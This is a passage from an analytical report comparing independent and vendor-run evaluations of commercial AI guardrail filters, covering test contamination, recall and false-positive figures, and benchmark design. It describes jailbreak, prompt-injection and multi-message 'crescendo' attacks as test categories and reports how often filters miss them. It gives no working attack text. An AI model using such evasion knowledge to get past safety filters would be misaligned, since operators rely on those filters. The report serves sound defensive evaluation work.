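The main problem with a secret test set is that nobody but the tester can check it. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect filter will score 95%, and neither the vendor nor the public can find out why. A tester can reduce this problem by publishing the labelling rules and a sample of messages, and by asking a second group to relabel some of the rest in confidence. If the tester also publishes a cryptographic hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the set before the test, they can later prove that nobody swapped messages after seeing the results. Outsiders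 can check the full set only after the tester stops using it and releases it.

### Newly written messages

Newly written prompts avoid direct overlap with a filter's training data, but they may be harder than the public ones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) found that open filters did worse, sometimes far worse, on 145 new prompts than on 1,300 public ones. Young suggested contamination as a possible cause, meaning that the filters had been trained on the public prompts. But many of the new prompts disguised a harmful request as ordinary business or research. Only 10 of the new prompts were harmless, compared with more than a third of the public ones, so a lenient filter would have scored worse on the new set even if it had memorized nothing.

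Using a language model to write test messages saves money, but the model can repeat old material. In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) generated a 50-message test this way and acknowledged a partial leak, because the model might have reproduced attacks that were already public.

The best safeguard is probably a control, a filter that can't have trained on the public set, such as an open-weight filter released before the set existed. Suppose a product's accuracy falls from 95% on public messages to 89% on new ones, while the control's falls from 90% to 88%. The new messages are probably a little harder, which leaves about four points of the product's drop unexplained. A tester needs about 320 public messages and 320 new ones just to have an 80% chance of detecting the product's six-point drop, and more to distinguish it from the control's drop.

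*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) shows why a check for the effects of training overlap needs a control. Its training set and one of its test sets drew on the same collection of chatbot conversations, so the researchers also scored the test prompts least like the training data. Scores fell by two or three points on those prompts, but they also fell for existing filters, which the paper says had no overlap with the training set, so the chosen prompts may have been harder.

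### Markers and memory tests

Some researchers put a marker string, a unique run of characters, in the files of a public test set. Honest developers can search for it and leave the files out of their training data. An outsider can also check whether a chatbot can complete the string, which would suggest it was trained on the files. This check doesn't work on a filter that only outputs "flag" or "allow", and it also fails if a developer copies the test messages without the marker.

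*Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures* (2025) watermarked its test data, which usually changed scores by less than one percentage point. It also added a license that forbids training on the data, but the license is useful only if someone can prove a breach.

Tests for memorized text have a similar weakness. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) showed that adding even part of a test set to a model's training data could significantly inflate its scores for finding security flaws in code. The paper also reports that existing models produced no matches when asked to complete code from one of those test sets. This is only weak evidence that the models hadn't trained on it, because a model can learn from an example without being able to repeat it.

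A tester could check for memorization in a filter that returns detailed scores, such as OpenAI's, by comparing its scores for each public message and several rewordings. If the filter is consistently more confident about the published wording, and a control filter isn't, memorization is a plausible explanation. Filters that return coarser verdicts would hide most of that difference, and Google's contract might forbid the experiment as an attempt to discover training data.

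## What have independent evaluations found?

Outsiders have published tests of only a few closed guardrail products, mostly the same five: Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, Google's Model Armor, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, OpenAI's moderation API and Lakera Guard. The broadest test is *BELLS-O* (2026), by Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia. It follows a smaller test, *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (2025), by Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn.

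Two tests from Singapore, *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) and *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), cover Asian languages. Two audits cover hate speech. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial services, and *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) tested the chat filter on the streaming site Twitch. The consultancy Wavestone compared nine tools in its *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*. The table also includes GuardSet-X, by Kang and colleagues, although it isn't clearly independent.

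| Study | Run by (funder, where known) | Closed products | Test data | Settings | Chief weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waibl and colleagues | CeSIA, a French AI safety center, and SPAR, a research program (UK AI Security Institute) | Lakera Guard, OpenAI, Azure | 1,400 requests, 1,300 answers, about 21,000 jailbreaks and prompt injections | Default policy for Lakera Guard | Only 300 harmless requests |
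| Mariaccia and colleagues | CeSIA | Lakera Guard | 990 plain requests, over 5,000 jailbreaks | Single messages, inputs only | Tests jailbreak detectors on plain requests |
| Chua and colleagues | GovTech, a Singapore government agency, and a Singapore university | Bedrock, Azure, Model Armor, OpenAI, Perspective | 1,341 messages in four languages | Defaults | 77% of messages are harmful |
| Tasawong and colleagues | AI Singapore, VISTEC and Google (Singapore's National Research Foundation) | Model Armor, Azure, OpenAI, Lakera Guard | 13,830 prompts and 7,810 responses in eight languages | All confidence levels | Scores from different parts aren't comparable |
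| Hartmann and colleagues | German universities and research institutes | Older services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw | Four public hate speech sets | Highest score among the relevant categories | Tests date from 2024 |
| Shukla and colleagues | Universities in India and the US | Twitch AutoMod | Over 107,000 comments | Strictest | Twitch doesn't sell AutoMod |
| Wavestone | A consultancy | Bedrock, Azure, Model Armor, Lakera Guard | Public prompts, one-third malicious | Defaults | No sample size |
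| Kang and colleagues | US universities and Virtue AI, an AI security company | Azure, Bedrock, OpenAI | Over 100,000 machine-written messages | Verdicts only, no scores | Two authors work at Virtue AI |

Most of these results identify the version tested only by date. Hartmann and colleagues found that Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI didn't document which model they were running or when they had updated it.

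### Thirty-three systems in one test

Waibl and colleagues tested 33 systems, including general-purpose language models that they asked to judge each message. For the main test they collected 1,100 harmful requests, 100 in each of 11 categories, and 300 harmless ones. They wrote some of the harmful requests themselves, took others from public sets and generated the rest with a language model. Two of the researchers approved every request, and they left out borderline cases. The table shows the three closed products and two open-weight filters.

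| Filter | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode (open-weight) | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| Lakera Guard | 89.6% | 20.3% |
| OpenAI moderation API | 74.1% | 2.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 (open-weight) | 70.4% | 2.0% |
| Azure AI Content Safety (one run) | 52.9% | 1.7% |

Lakera Guard caught more harmful requests than the other two closed products, but it also flagged about 61 of 300 harmless everyday questions on varied subjects. At those rates, if one live message in a thousand were harmful, only about one flag in 230 would be correct. A hospital chatbot that received 10,000 harmless messages a day would block about 2,000 of them. Customers could probably do better by adjusting the default policy, but the study doesn't show by how much.

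Azure's 53% is an average across categories with very different results. Azure caught 87% of requests in the four categories that match its standard ones, such as hate and self-harm. In the other seven it caught 34%, and in one of those, requests for help with hacking, it caught just 7%. The overall figure would mislead both a company that mainly wants to keep slurs and pornography out of its chatbot and one that worries about malware.

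OpenAI's filter was also uneven. It caught 95% of requests involving physical harm but 38% of those involving scams and manipulation.

Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300 harmless requests, but with so small a sample, its actual false positive rate could still be about 1%. The set also leaves out the borderline questions that filters are most likely to block by mistake, such as a patient asking about an overdose.

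The researchers found one flaw in their own test. In the first run, a small model from the French company Mistral had by far the highest recall, at about 97%. An uncensored Mistral model had written some of the test messages, and the researchers suspected that the small model was picking up on that model's writing style. They had an unrelated model reword the 380 machine-written harmful requests, and the small model's recall fell to 94%. Since the reworded messages were only about a third of the harmful requests, recall on them must have fallen by around nine points. No other system's score changed much. A tester who generates messages with one company's model and then tests that company's filter could easily make the same mistake without noticing.

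In a separate test of jailbreaks, Lakera Guard caught 95% of the harmful ones and flagged 82% of harmless requests written as jailbreaks. Whether those flags are mistakes depends on the customer. Waibl and colleagues labelled a message harmless if the underlying request was harmless, such as a gardening question wrapped in a jailbreak template. But a security team might well want to know that somebody was trying out such templates.

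Lakera Guard caught 96% of prompt injections and wrongly flagged 14% of harmless inputs. PIGuard, a detector that anyone can run locally, caught 92% and wrongly flagged 0.3%. Both injection datasets used in the tests were public by 2024, so either product could have been trained on them.

Specialized filters did much worse in the 2025 test. Mariaccia and colleagues found that leading general-purpose models beat all of them when asked whether a message was harmful. Lakera Guard caught 67% of plain harmful requests and 78% of jailbreaks. (The paper's summary table seems to have these two columns swapped, because the results by category average 66.5% for plain requests.) LLM Guard, an open-source tool, caught 80% of the jailbreaks but almost none of the plain requests.

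That last result is weak evidence of how well LLM Guard does its job, because the 2026 study classifies it as a detector of jailbreaks and prompt injections. Waibl and colleagues ran each specialized filter only on the task it was mainly built for. They also included stronger open-weight filters, and the general models' lead on plain requests disappeared. On jailbreaks, the general models still did better overall because the specialized detectors flagged so many harmless messages.

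### Hate speech without slurs

Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five moderation services between March and August 2024. Two of their four datasets show how much the choice of test matters. Civil Comments contains fairly long comments by real people, and the hate in them is mostly explicit. ToxiGen is largely machine-written, and its hate is largely implicit. For example, one message ties a person's worth to the melanin in their skin without using a slur or naming any group.

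| Service | Recall, Civil Comments | False positive rate, Civil Comments | Recall, ToxiGen | False positive rate, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 91.9% | 7.5% | 48.1% | 7.2% |
| Azure Content Moderator | 71.9% | 20.4% | 36.1% | 16.4% |
| Google Natural Language API | 98.2% | 58.4% | 64.5% | 39.1% |
| OpenAI moderation API | 74.4% | 17.1% | 46.2% | 5.6% |
| Perspective API | 79.1% | 3.3% | 24.6% | 1.2% |

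(The paper's miss rate for OpenAI on ToxiGen would put its recall at 66.8%, but that doesn't fit the accuracy in the same row. The table gives the recall that the accuracy implies.)

Recall for Perspective, which Jigsaw developed, fell from 79% to 25%. Jigsaw also published the Civil Comments dataset, on which Hartmann and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.97 for Perspective. That matches what Jigsaw reports from its own tests. On HateXplain, a dataset of short posts, the AUC was 0.70. A buyer who had read only Jigsaw's documentation would have overestimated how well Perspective performs on posts like these.

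The errors also varied by group. ToxiGen has 200 hateful and 200 harmless messages about Jewish people, and Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, including at least 185 of the harmless ones. Its high recall on this group is therefore weak evidence that it can tell hateful messages from harmless ones. Microsoft's service, by contrast, tended to miss abuse of Asian and Latino people.

To find out why, the researchers replaced words for minorities with words for the corresponding majority and left the rest of each sentence unchanged. On average, a sentence with the word "gay" scored 0.24 higher for hate, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the same sentence with the majority term. For the broader label "LGBTQ+", the difference was 0.05. The likely explanation is that "gay" appears mostly in hateful sentences in the training data, so the services treat the word itself as evidence of hate.

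Two of the researchers then read about 2,000 of the errors on ToxiGen and HateXplain. Neutral sentences that mentioned a group were a common cause of false positives, especially for Microsoft. Other false positives were replies to hate speech, or slurs that members of a group were using about themselves. The researchers also disagreed with some of the labels, so some of the errors in the table are labeling mistakes in the datasets. Depending on the service, they judged the message hateful in 2% to 13% of their verdicts on supposed false positives, and harmless in 7% to 12% of their verdicts on supposed misses.

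Shukla and colleagues found the same reliance on vocabulary in Twitch's AutoMod. At the strictest setting, it flagged 22% of hateful messages. When the researchers added slurs to the messages it had missed, it removed all of those messages. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to teach or encourage people. The researchers tested it in private streams so no viewers saw the messages, but Twitch kept banning their bots and they had to create 30 developer accounts. They suspect Twitch's anti-fraud systems were responsible for the bans.

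The pattern extends beyond English. *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024) tested OpenAI's and Jigsaw's filters on German hate speech and counted 315 persistent errors. Many involved replies to hate speech or reports about hate crimes.

A buyer in late 2026 can't use the audit's 2024 scores to choose a product. OpenAI replaced its moderation model in September 2024, a month after Hartmann and colleagues finished, and Perspective is about to close. The audit covered other Amazon, Google and Microsoft services, not Bedrock Guardrails, Model Armor or Azure AI Content Safety. It is more useful as a list of things to test for, and a tester could run the same word swaps on any filter that returns detailed scores.

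### Singlish, Tamil and Thai

Chua and colleagues tested filters on RabakBench, a set of 1,341 messages in Singlish, the Singaporean variety of English, with translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They report that most of the filters treated "jump down MRT track" (the MRT is the city's metro) as a serious threat of self-harm, although Singaporeans may say they want to do this when they are merely fed up. Three language models labelled the messages by majority vote, and their labels agreed fairly well with those of human experts on a sample.

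Bedrock's F1 score was 66.5% in Singlish, 18.5% in Malay and 0.6% in both Chinese and Tamil. At 0.6%, it caught perhaps three or four of about 1,030 harmful messages. Chua and colleagues tested every product on its default settings, and a filter that misses this much has probably not been set up to read the language at all. A bank in Singapore that turned on the default filter and tested it only in English would not have found the problem.

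Chua and colleagues' averages across the four languages were 69.5% for Model Armor, 66.2% for Azure, 51.1% for OpenAI and 21.5% for Bedrock. These averages are not a fair ranking, because about a fifth of the messages came from a program that searched for mistakes by particular filters, including OpenAI's, Amazon's and Azure's but not Google's Model Armor. Model Armor's small lead over Azure could come entirely from this difference.

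The other reason is that 77% of the messages are harmful. A filter that flagged every message would have had a precision of 77%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of about 87%, higher than the average F1 score of any of the 13 filters tested. A filter can therefore raise its score by over-blocking, one of the faults the researchers wanted to expose.

Tasawong and colleagues ranked the products by a different measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages a filter's precision over all levels of recall. A perfect filter scores 100, and one that guesses at random scores the percentage of messages that are harmful. The table shows two parts of their test in which about half the prompts are harmful. For the translated part, they machine-translated English prompts from public sets into seven Southeast Asian languages and had people correct the translations. For the local part,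 native speakers wrote new prompts about local subjects, in English and in their own language.

| Filter | Translated: English | Translated: Southeast Asian | Local: English | Local: Southeast Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Armor | 79.1 | 72.5 | 86.6 | 75.6 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 80.0 | 74.5 | 88.5 | 83.1 |
| OpenAI moderation API | 88.0 | 78.3 | 95.3 | 86.4 |
| Lakera Guard | 82.4 | 72.6 | 88.9 | 76.6 |
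| Qwen3Guard 8B (open-weight) | 94.1 | 90.6 | 96.3 | 95.3 |

All four closed products did worse outside English. In the translated part, contamination could explain some of the gap, since the products may have been trained on the English originals but not on the new translations. Contamination can't easily explain the gaps in the local part, where both versions were new. The gaps for Model Armor and Lakera Guard were larger there. Tamil and Burmese were the hardest languages.

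OpenAI's filter came first of the four here and third in RabakBench, well behind Model Armor. Thresholds may explain the difference. Chua and colleagues counted a message as flagged if a filter that returns probabilities scored it above 0.5, whereas Tasawong and colleagues' measure covers every threshold. When they varied the threshold for an open-weight filter, Llama Guard 3, its F1 score peaked near 0.1. If OpenAI's filter behaves similarly, a customer in Singapore could improve its performance considerably by lowering the threshold.

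Two of Tasawong's coauthors work at Google, which sells Model Armor. This affiliation would be more concerning if Model Armor had ranked first, but its average on prompts was the lowest of the four.

In a third part of the test, the prompts asked for content such as fake news encouraging people to break a local taboo. The four products' scores in English fell to between 30 and 46, which Tasawong and colleagues attribute to a lack of cultural knowledge. Part of the fall may come from how the prompts were labelled. Many were "sensitive" prompts on which the labellers couldn't agree, and the researchers counted these as safe. That reduces the share of harmful prompts, which lowers any filter's score regardless of how well it handles Thai taboos.

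### Finance, law and code

GuardBench, a collection of 40 existing datasets that Elias Bassani and Ignacio Sanchez published in 2024, has been useful for comparing open-weight filters. But according to Mariaccia and colleagues, it covers mainly IBM's Granite models, Llama Guard and a few related models. Buyers can therefore learn little from it about closed products.

Kang and colleagues built GuardSet-X from the published policies of social networks, bar associations, financial regulators and other sources. They collected the policies with a program and used GPT-4o to turn them into over 1,000 specific rules. Uncensored language models then wrote messages that broke each rule, along with harmless messages on the same subject. The harmless messages make the test harder because a filter can't pass by reacting to the topic alone. The table gives recall in some of the domains.

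| Domain | Azure | Bedrock | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media (messaging) | 12.7% | 27.9% | 14.7% |
| Finance | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.1% |
| Law | 0.3% | 33.1% | 4.8% |
| Education | 1.8% | 43.9% | 3.7% |
| Code generation | 0.1% | 37.4% | 0.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 1.8% | 79.7% | 46.9% |

Azure's narrow categories explain most of its low scores, but they less easily explain its low score for social media, because the platforms' rules cover hate and sexual content, which Azure's categories include. In Waibl and colleagues' test, Azure caught at least 90% of requests in those two categories. The two results could both be right, because Waibl and colleagues used blatant requests, while Kang and colleagues varied the severity of theirs. Which result is more relevant to a buyer depends on the kind of messages its users send.

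Bedrock had the highest recall of the three in every domain, but it also flagged many harmless messages. In finance, its recall and F1 score imply a precision of about 81%. If half of the finance messages are harmless, as the study's design suggests, its false positive rate was roughly 12%. A bank's customers would probably have fewer harmless messages blocked, because they mostly ask about balances and cards rather than the limits of insider trading law.

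Newer versions were sometimes worse. On messages based on the EU's AI Act, Llama Guard 2 had a recall of 53% and Llama Guard 4 had 4%.

*BabelSafe* (2026) also built its test from policies, in several languages, and OpenAI's filter never scored above 2% on it. The paper also tested its authors' own filter, which gave them an interest in a hard test, but the result is close to GuardSet-X's figures for law, education and code. A general moderation filter evidently does a poor job of enforcing a detailed policy it was not built for.

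### A consultancy's comparison

Wavestone's 2025 comparison is the most favorable to the large cloud platforms. Wavestone sent a public set of prompts, one-third of them malicious, to nine tools in their default configuration. Bedrock, Azure and Model Armor all had F1 scores above 80%. Azure never flagged a legitimate prompt, and Bedrock blocked the largest number of malicious ones.

If Azure had no false positives and an F1 score above 80%, it must have caught at least two-thirds of the malicious prompts. That is more than it caught in Waibl and colleagues' test and far more than in GuardSet-X. Wavestone doesn't identify the dataset or say how many prompts it used, so nobody can tell whether the prompts were easier, suited Azure's categories or had been in its training data.

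The results for the open-source tools also suggest a problem with the set-up. NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI marked every prompt as malicious, and LLM Guard marked every prompt as legitimate. A working filter rarely does either, and LLM Guard caught plenty of attacks in both of the French tests. Some of these tools probably need configuring before they give sensible results. Wavestone's choice to test defaults was reasonable, but these results mostly reflect the default settings.

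In a second test, Wavestone used an automated attack tool to try various jailbreaks and prompt injections, and it reports that the three cloud filters blocked between 95% and 97% of them. The filters sat in front of a language model, and the write-up doesn't make clear how Wavestone kept the model's own refusals out of that count. Raising the sensitivity of Bedrock and Model Armor blocked more attacks but also more harmless prompts.

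Wavestone, a consultancy, concluded that customers should configure their filters for each use. Its article lists no sponsor, and the firm doesn't appear to sell a filter, but it advises companies on deploying AI and so has some interest in reaching that conclusion.

### Products and uses without a public test

Zeltser's catalogue lists more than a hundred products, and these studies cover five of the current ones. None of the studies includes Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS, F5 AI Guardrails or SentinelOne's Prompt Security. Palo Alto Networks' ban on publishing results could by itself explain why Prisma AIRS is missing, but ease of access must also matter, because researchers start with what they can reach and a free account is much easier to get than an enterprise contract. *TWGuard* (2026) notes that research has concentrated on filters that researchers can download rather than on vendors'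 APIs.

Governments have carried out or funded some of these evaluations. GovTech built RabakBench with university researchers and named the products in its published results, and the UK AI Security Institute gave Waibl and colleagues a grant. Both projects tested products with only the access an ordinary customer has.

The tests also leave out much of what customers now use filters for. Waibl and colleagues didn't cover AI agents, real traffic, or attacks spread over several messages. None of the other studies measured how well a closed product checks an agent's tool calls, how reliably a product masks card numbers and other personal data, or how well OpenAI's filter handles images. A company whose agent reads email and issues refunds therefore has almost no independent evidence of how well a filter would protect that agent.

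Researchers have studied the screening of models' answers less than the screening of users' requests. Waibl and colleagues tested Lakera Guard and OpenAI's filter on answers and found recall of 94% and 70%, respectively. Tasawong and colleagues tested Model Armor on answers, and also found that the open-weight Llama Guard 3 misclassified more than 99% of exchanges in which a harmless question received a harmful answer. It would be worth checking closed products for the same weakness.

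Language coverage is also limited. Apart from the tests in Asian languages above, there are a few in German, including *Digital Guardians* (2025), which used reader comments from online newspapers. Most multilingual tests also treat each language as uniform. *TWGuard* points out that a filter that handles Chinese in general may misclassify Chinese written in Taiwan.

Apart from AI Watchman's weekly checks, nearly all of these tests cover a single point in time. Hartmann and colleagues repeated their main experiments after about three months and got consistent results, which suggests their findings were reliable for those services in mid-2024. Nobody seems to have run the same recall test on successive versions of Bedrock Guardrails or Model Armor, so public evidence doesn't show whether either product is improving.

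## Can comparisons published by vendors be trusted?

Independent tests cover so few products that a buyer looking for a comparison will mostly find ones that vendors ran. The guardrail vendors DKnownAI, GuardionAI, Fiddler and Enkrypt AI have each published a test that their own product won. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested DKnownAI Guard, their company's filter for AI agents, in *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*. GuardionAI maintains a *Prompt Security Leaderboard*. Fiddler published *Enterprise Guardrails Benchmarks Analysis* (2025), and Enkrypt AI published *Ensuring AI Safety and Compliance* (2024), which calls Enkrypt AI "the clear leader".

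*How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, compares the built-in filters of three unnamed cloud platforms and leaves out Palo Alto Networks' own product. In all five cases, the publisher chose the test messages and the settings.

| Comparison | Ranked first | Test messages | Share that are attacks | Rivals' settings | Can outsiders get the data? |
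|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | DKnownAI Guard | 1,018 from eight public sets, with new labels | 84% | A different cut-off for each product | The original sets, but not the new labels |
| *Prompt Security Leaderboard* | GuardionAI's ModernGuard | 30 types of attack, source not given | 55–59%, judging by the scores | "Medium to medium-high" | No |
| Fiddler | Fiddler | Public sets, not named | 50% | Low, medium or high | Not without the names |
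| Enkrypt AI | Enkrypt AI | Prompts of up to 7,000 tokens, source not given | Not given | Not given | No |
| Unit 42 | Its own product wasn't in the test | 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks | 11% | Strictest | Mostly, from named public sets |

A vendor that lost its own test would probably not publish it, so a win is weak evidence even if the vendor ran the test honestly.

The results also conflict. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails caught 87% of attacks in Li and colleagues' test but 6% on GuardionAI's leaderboard. Fiddler's jailbreak score for Bedrock implies that Bedrock caught at least 85%. Part of the gap probably comes from which filters each tester used. GuardionAI used only the filters for prompt injection and jailbreaks, whereas Li and colleagues counted a flag from any filter, including those for hate and violence. Many of Li and colleagues' messages were also requests for harmful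 content. The attacks and test dates differed too. A buyer can't average these figures to estimate how good Bedrock is.

### Choosing the messages

Unit 42's test shows how much a false positive rate depends on the choice of harmless prompts. One of the three platforms wrongly blocked 131 of 1,000 harmless prompts, by far the most. But 95 of the 131 were math questions, from a public set of math problems that Unit 42 had included. Without that set, the platform would have blocked 36 harmless prompts. Its false positive rate matters a lot to a company building a math tutor and much less to a bank.

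The choice of attacks matters just as much. GuardionAI included "crescendo" attacks, in which the attacker starts with innocent questions and works up to a harmful one over several messages. These attacks will lower the score of Google's Model Armor, which checks each message separately. Including them is reasonable because real attackers use them, but the tester decides how many to include, and a vendor whose filter checks whole conversations would have a reason to include many.

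A vendor can also favor itself without meaning to, by testing on the kinds of attack it trained on. GuardionAI's *ModernGuard-1* says the company trained its newer filter partly on attacks from its own red-teaming (attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses), but doesn't say where the leaderboard's attacks came from. If they also came from GuardionAI's red team, its filter had a large advantage over rivals that weren't trained on that team's attacks. Fiddler says none of its test examples appear in its training data, but it may have trained on other messages from the same collections.

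Li and colleagues drew all their messages from sets whose creators had labelled every message harmful. The company's staff then reviewed the messages and judged 166 of the 1,018 harmless. DKnownAI Guard correctly let through 150 of the 166 and Bedrock 149, so the claim to rank first on harmless messages depends on a one-message lead, and changing one label could have produced a tie. According to the paper, the staff relabelled the messages before running the filters, which is the right order. Still, people who build a filter are likely to judge harm by the same standard they built into it.

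The paper also explains the errors on harmless messages inconsistently. It first attributes them to difficult data "rather than a deficiency in the guardrails themselves", but then calls Azure's low score a sign of a common deficiency.

### Settings and answer keys

Li and colleagues had to turn each product's output into "blocked" or "allowed", and they used different thresholds for different products. They counted any severity above zero as a block for Azure's harmful content filter, which tends to raise its false positives. For Lakera Guard, they counted only high-confidence detections, which tends to lower its recall. Lakera still caught 812 of the 852 attacks, only ten fewer than DKnownAI Guard, so a looser threshold might have put it first on recall while producing more false alarms.

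Other evidence suggests the cut-off made a difference. Lakera Guard flagged 13% of Li and colleagues' harmless messages, which they describe as highly ambiguous. It flagged more, 20%, of the ordinary harmless questions in Waibl and colleagues' test, which used Lakera's default policy.

Fiddler reports each filter's "best F1", which appears to mean the score at whichever threshold worked best on the test data. Fiddler's own filter returns a continuous score, so Fiddler could choose from many thresholds for it, but from only three each for Bedrock and Azure. Fiddler's lead over Bedrock on jailbreaks was two points (0.94 to 0.92), and the wider choice could account for some of it. It would be fairer to choose every product's threshold on one set of messages and measure its performance on another. Fiddler also lists a price for "OpenAI Moderation (LLM-as-a-Judge)", although OpenAI's moderation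 API is free, so it isn't clear which OpenAI product Fiddler tested.

Strict settings can make a filter look better or worse. Unit 42 tested each platform at its strictest settings to give it the best chance of catching attacks. This was a fair test of recall, but it exaggerated how often a customer on normal settings would see false alarms.

TrueFoundry sells a gateway that connects customers to several vendors' filters. *Benchmarking LLM Guardrail Providers* (Kumar, 2026) describes TrueFoundry's test, which gave each filter its own answer key because vendors can reasonably disagree about borderline messages. This avoids penalizing a filter for following its own policy. But two filters could give opposite verdicts on the same message and both be marked correct, which makes their scores hard to compare.

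Kumar concludes that no provider is best at every task, which would benefit a company that sells access to several providers. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the prompt injection test included only one product, and so did the test for personal data.

### When the share of attacks changes the winner

GuardionAI ranks products by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

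The harmonic mean is low if either number is low, so a filter can't get a good F1 score by being cautious or by flagging everything, at least when attacks are rare. In terms of recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and prevalence *p*, the formula becomes

F1 = 2*rp* / (*p* + *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The leaderboard doesn't give *p*, but its precision, recall and false positive rates imply that attacks made up between 55% and 59% of the test. Hardly any customer's traffic contains such a high share of attacks. The table uses the recall and false positive rate that GuardionAI measured for each product and changes only the share of attacks.

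| Filter | Recall | False positive rate | F1 in GuardionAI's test | F1 if 10% are attacks | F1 if 1% are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardionAI ModernGuard | 84.6% | 16.3% | 86.3% | 51% | 9% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 27.9% | 2.4% | 43.0% | 37% | 15% |
| Google Model Armor | 10.7% | 4.7% | 18.7% | 14% | 4% |
| Bedrock Guardrails | 5.7% | 0.3% | 10.8% | 11% | 8% |
| A filter that flags everything | 100% | 100% | About 73% | 18% | 2% |

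GuardionAI scores twice as high as Azure in its own test, but Azure overtakes it when attacks make up less than about 4% of traffic. At 1%, Azure leads, and Bedrock, which ranked last in the original test, scores almost as high as GuardionAI. A useless filter that flagged every message would have come second in the original test.

Although Azure leads on F1 when 1% of messages are attacks, the better purchase depends on how much harm missed attacks and false alarms would do to the buyer. In 100,000 messages with 1,000 attacks, GuardionAI's filter would stop 846 attacks and wrongly block about 16,100 harmless messages, while Azure's would stop 279 attacks and block about 2,400 harmless messages. GuardionAI's would therefore block about 24 more harmless messages for every extra attack it stopped. A bank whose AI agent can transfer money might accept that, but a hospital whose chatbot answers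 questions about bills probably wouldn't. F1 doesn't reflect this difference because it gives a missed attack and a false alarm the same weight.

The 1% attack rate is also only an assumption. If one message in a thousand were an attack, the filter would block about 245 harmless messages for each extra attack it caught. GuardionAI's filter also might not block 16% of a real customer's harmless messages. The leaderboard doesn't describe the harmless messages in the test, and if they closely resembled attacks, the rate on ordinary traffic could be much lower.

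The comparison also uses only one setting for each product. GuardionAI's newer filter lets customers choose the threshold, and the older one may too. Comparing the products at the same false positive rate would be fairer, but the leaderboard doesn't give ModernGuard's recall at Azure's rate of 2.4%.

A second version of the table makes the rivals' scores even harder to use. In it, GuardionAI reports an F1 score of 96.3% for ModernGuard-1, released in January 2026, and repeats the rivals' scores under new headings. Azure's 93.5% and 27.9%, which the leaderboard listed as precision and recall, are now labelled as its scores in English and in other languages. The leaderboard's headings are probably right, because a precision of 93.5% and a recall of 27.9% give Azure's F1 score of 43.0%. The error rates also differ. Bedrock misses 94.3% of attacks in one version and 5.1% in the other, but has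 the same F1 score in both.

### The vendors' case

Vendors have some advantages as testers. They see new attacks in their customers' traffic, they can pay people to label messages, and they lose business if a rival's filter catches more. Their tests have also covered subjects that the independent studies missed, such as attacks spread over several messages, which GuardionAI tested. Kumar tested Azure's detection of personal data on 400 messages. Azure found the data in about 186 of the 215 messages that contained any and raised no false alarms. The test was small, though, and TrueFoundry wrote the messages itself.

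Publishing the data lets others check a vendor's work. Guardrails AI's *The Most Comprehensive AI Guardrails Benchmark Is Here* says that the company released its dataset and code so that others could reproduce its results. Even partial disclosure helps. Because Li and colleagues published their raw counts and cut-offs, readers can tell that their lead over Bedrock depended on one message. Readers can work out the share of attacks in GuardionAI's test only because the company published more than F1 scores.

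Unit 42 named its sources and gave detailed counts, but the counts for one platform don't add up. It reports that the platform's input filter blocked 65 of the 123 jailbreaks and missed 51, which leaves seven unaccounted for. Depending on which number is right, the filter's recall was 53% or 59%. Because Unit 42 didn't name the platforms, others can't easily check which. Leaving the names out may have avoided a dispute with three large companies, but it also made the results useless for choosing among them. Palo Alto Networks has an interest in the general conclusion, since it sells a filter to customers who don't think their platform's own filter is good enough.

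When a vendor publishes its test data, others can rerun the test and confirm the arithmetic, but if the vendor's choice of messages was biased, the rerun will be too. Rivals can also train on the published messages. A rival that objects to the selection can publish its own test, but buyers then have two tests with different winners. Alice (2025), another vendor, tested six prompt injection detectors and ranked itself first, with an F1 score of 0.857. Judging from its figures, about 35% of its test messages were attacks, compared with 84% in DKnownAI's test.

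### How antivirus testers handle the problem

Antivirus makers and testers share testing standards through the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), a nonprofit whose board includes people from both groups. Its members approved draft standards in May 2017, according to Global Security Mag's *AMTSO Membership Approves Major Step Forward in Testing Standards*. AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) is a later version.

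A laboratory that follows AMTSO's standard writes a test plan with its methods and dates, and must formally notify the vendors before the test starts. Vendors can comment during the test and again at the end. According to AMTSO's *Standards Commentary Phase 2 (non-members)*, AMTSO must publish the official comments of vendors that chose to become "participants", but does not have to publish those of other vendors whose products the laboratory included.

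The antivirus company Sophos argued in *Independent testing isn't perfect but it still helps make security products better* (2017) that a test is unfair if vendors can't comment on the method or check their configuration. It also supported testers' right "to test any available product without limitation". These positions are compatible because a vendor can correct a wrong setting without having a veto over the result.

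Advance notice is riskier with a hosted guardrail product than with antivirus software on a laboratory's own computer. A vendor that knows the date of the test and the tester's account could apply stricter settings to that account. None of the vendors here is known to have done this. A laboratory could check by sending some of the same messages from an account the vendor doesn't know about, if the contract allows it.

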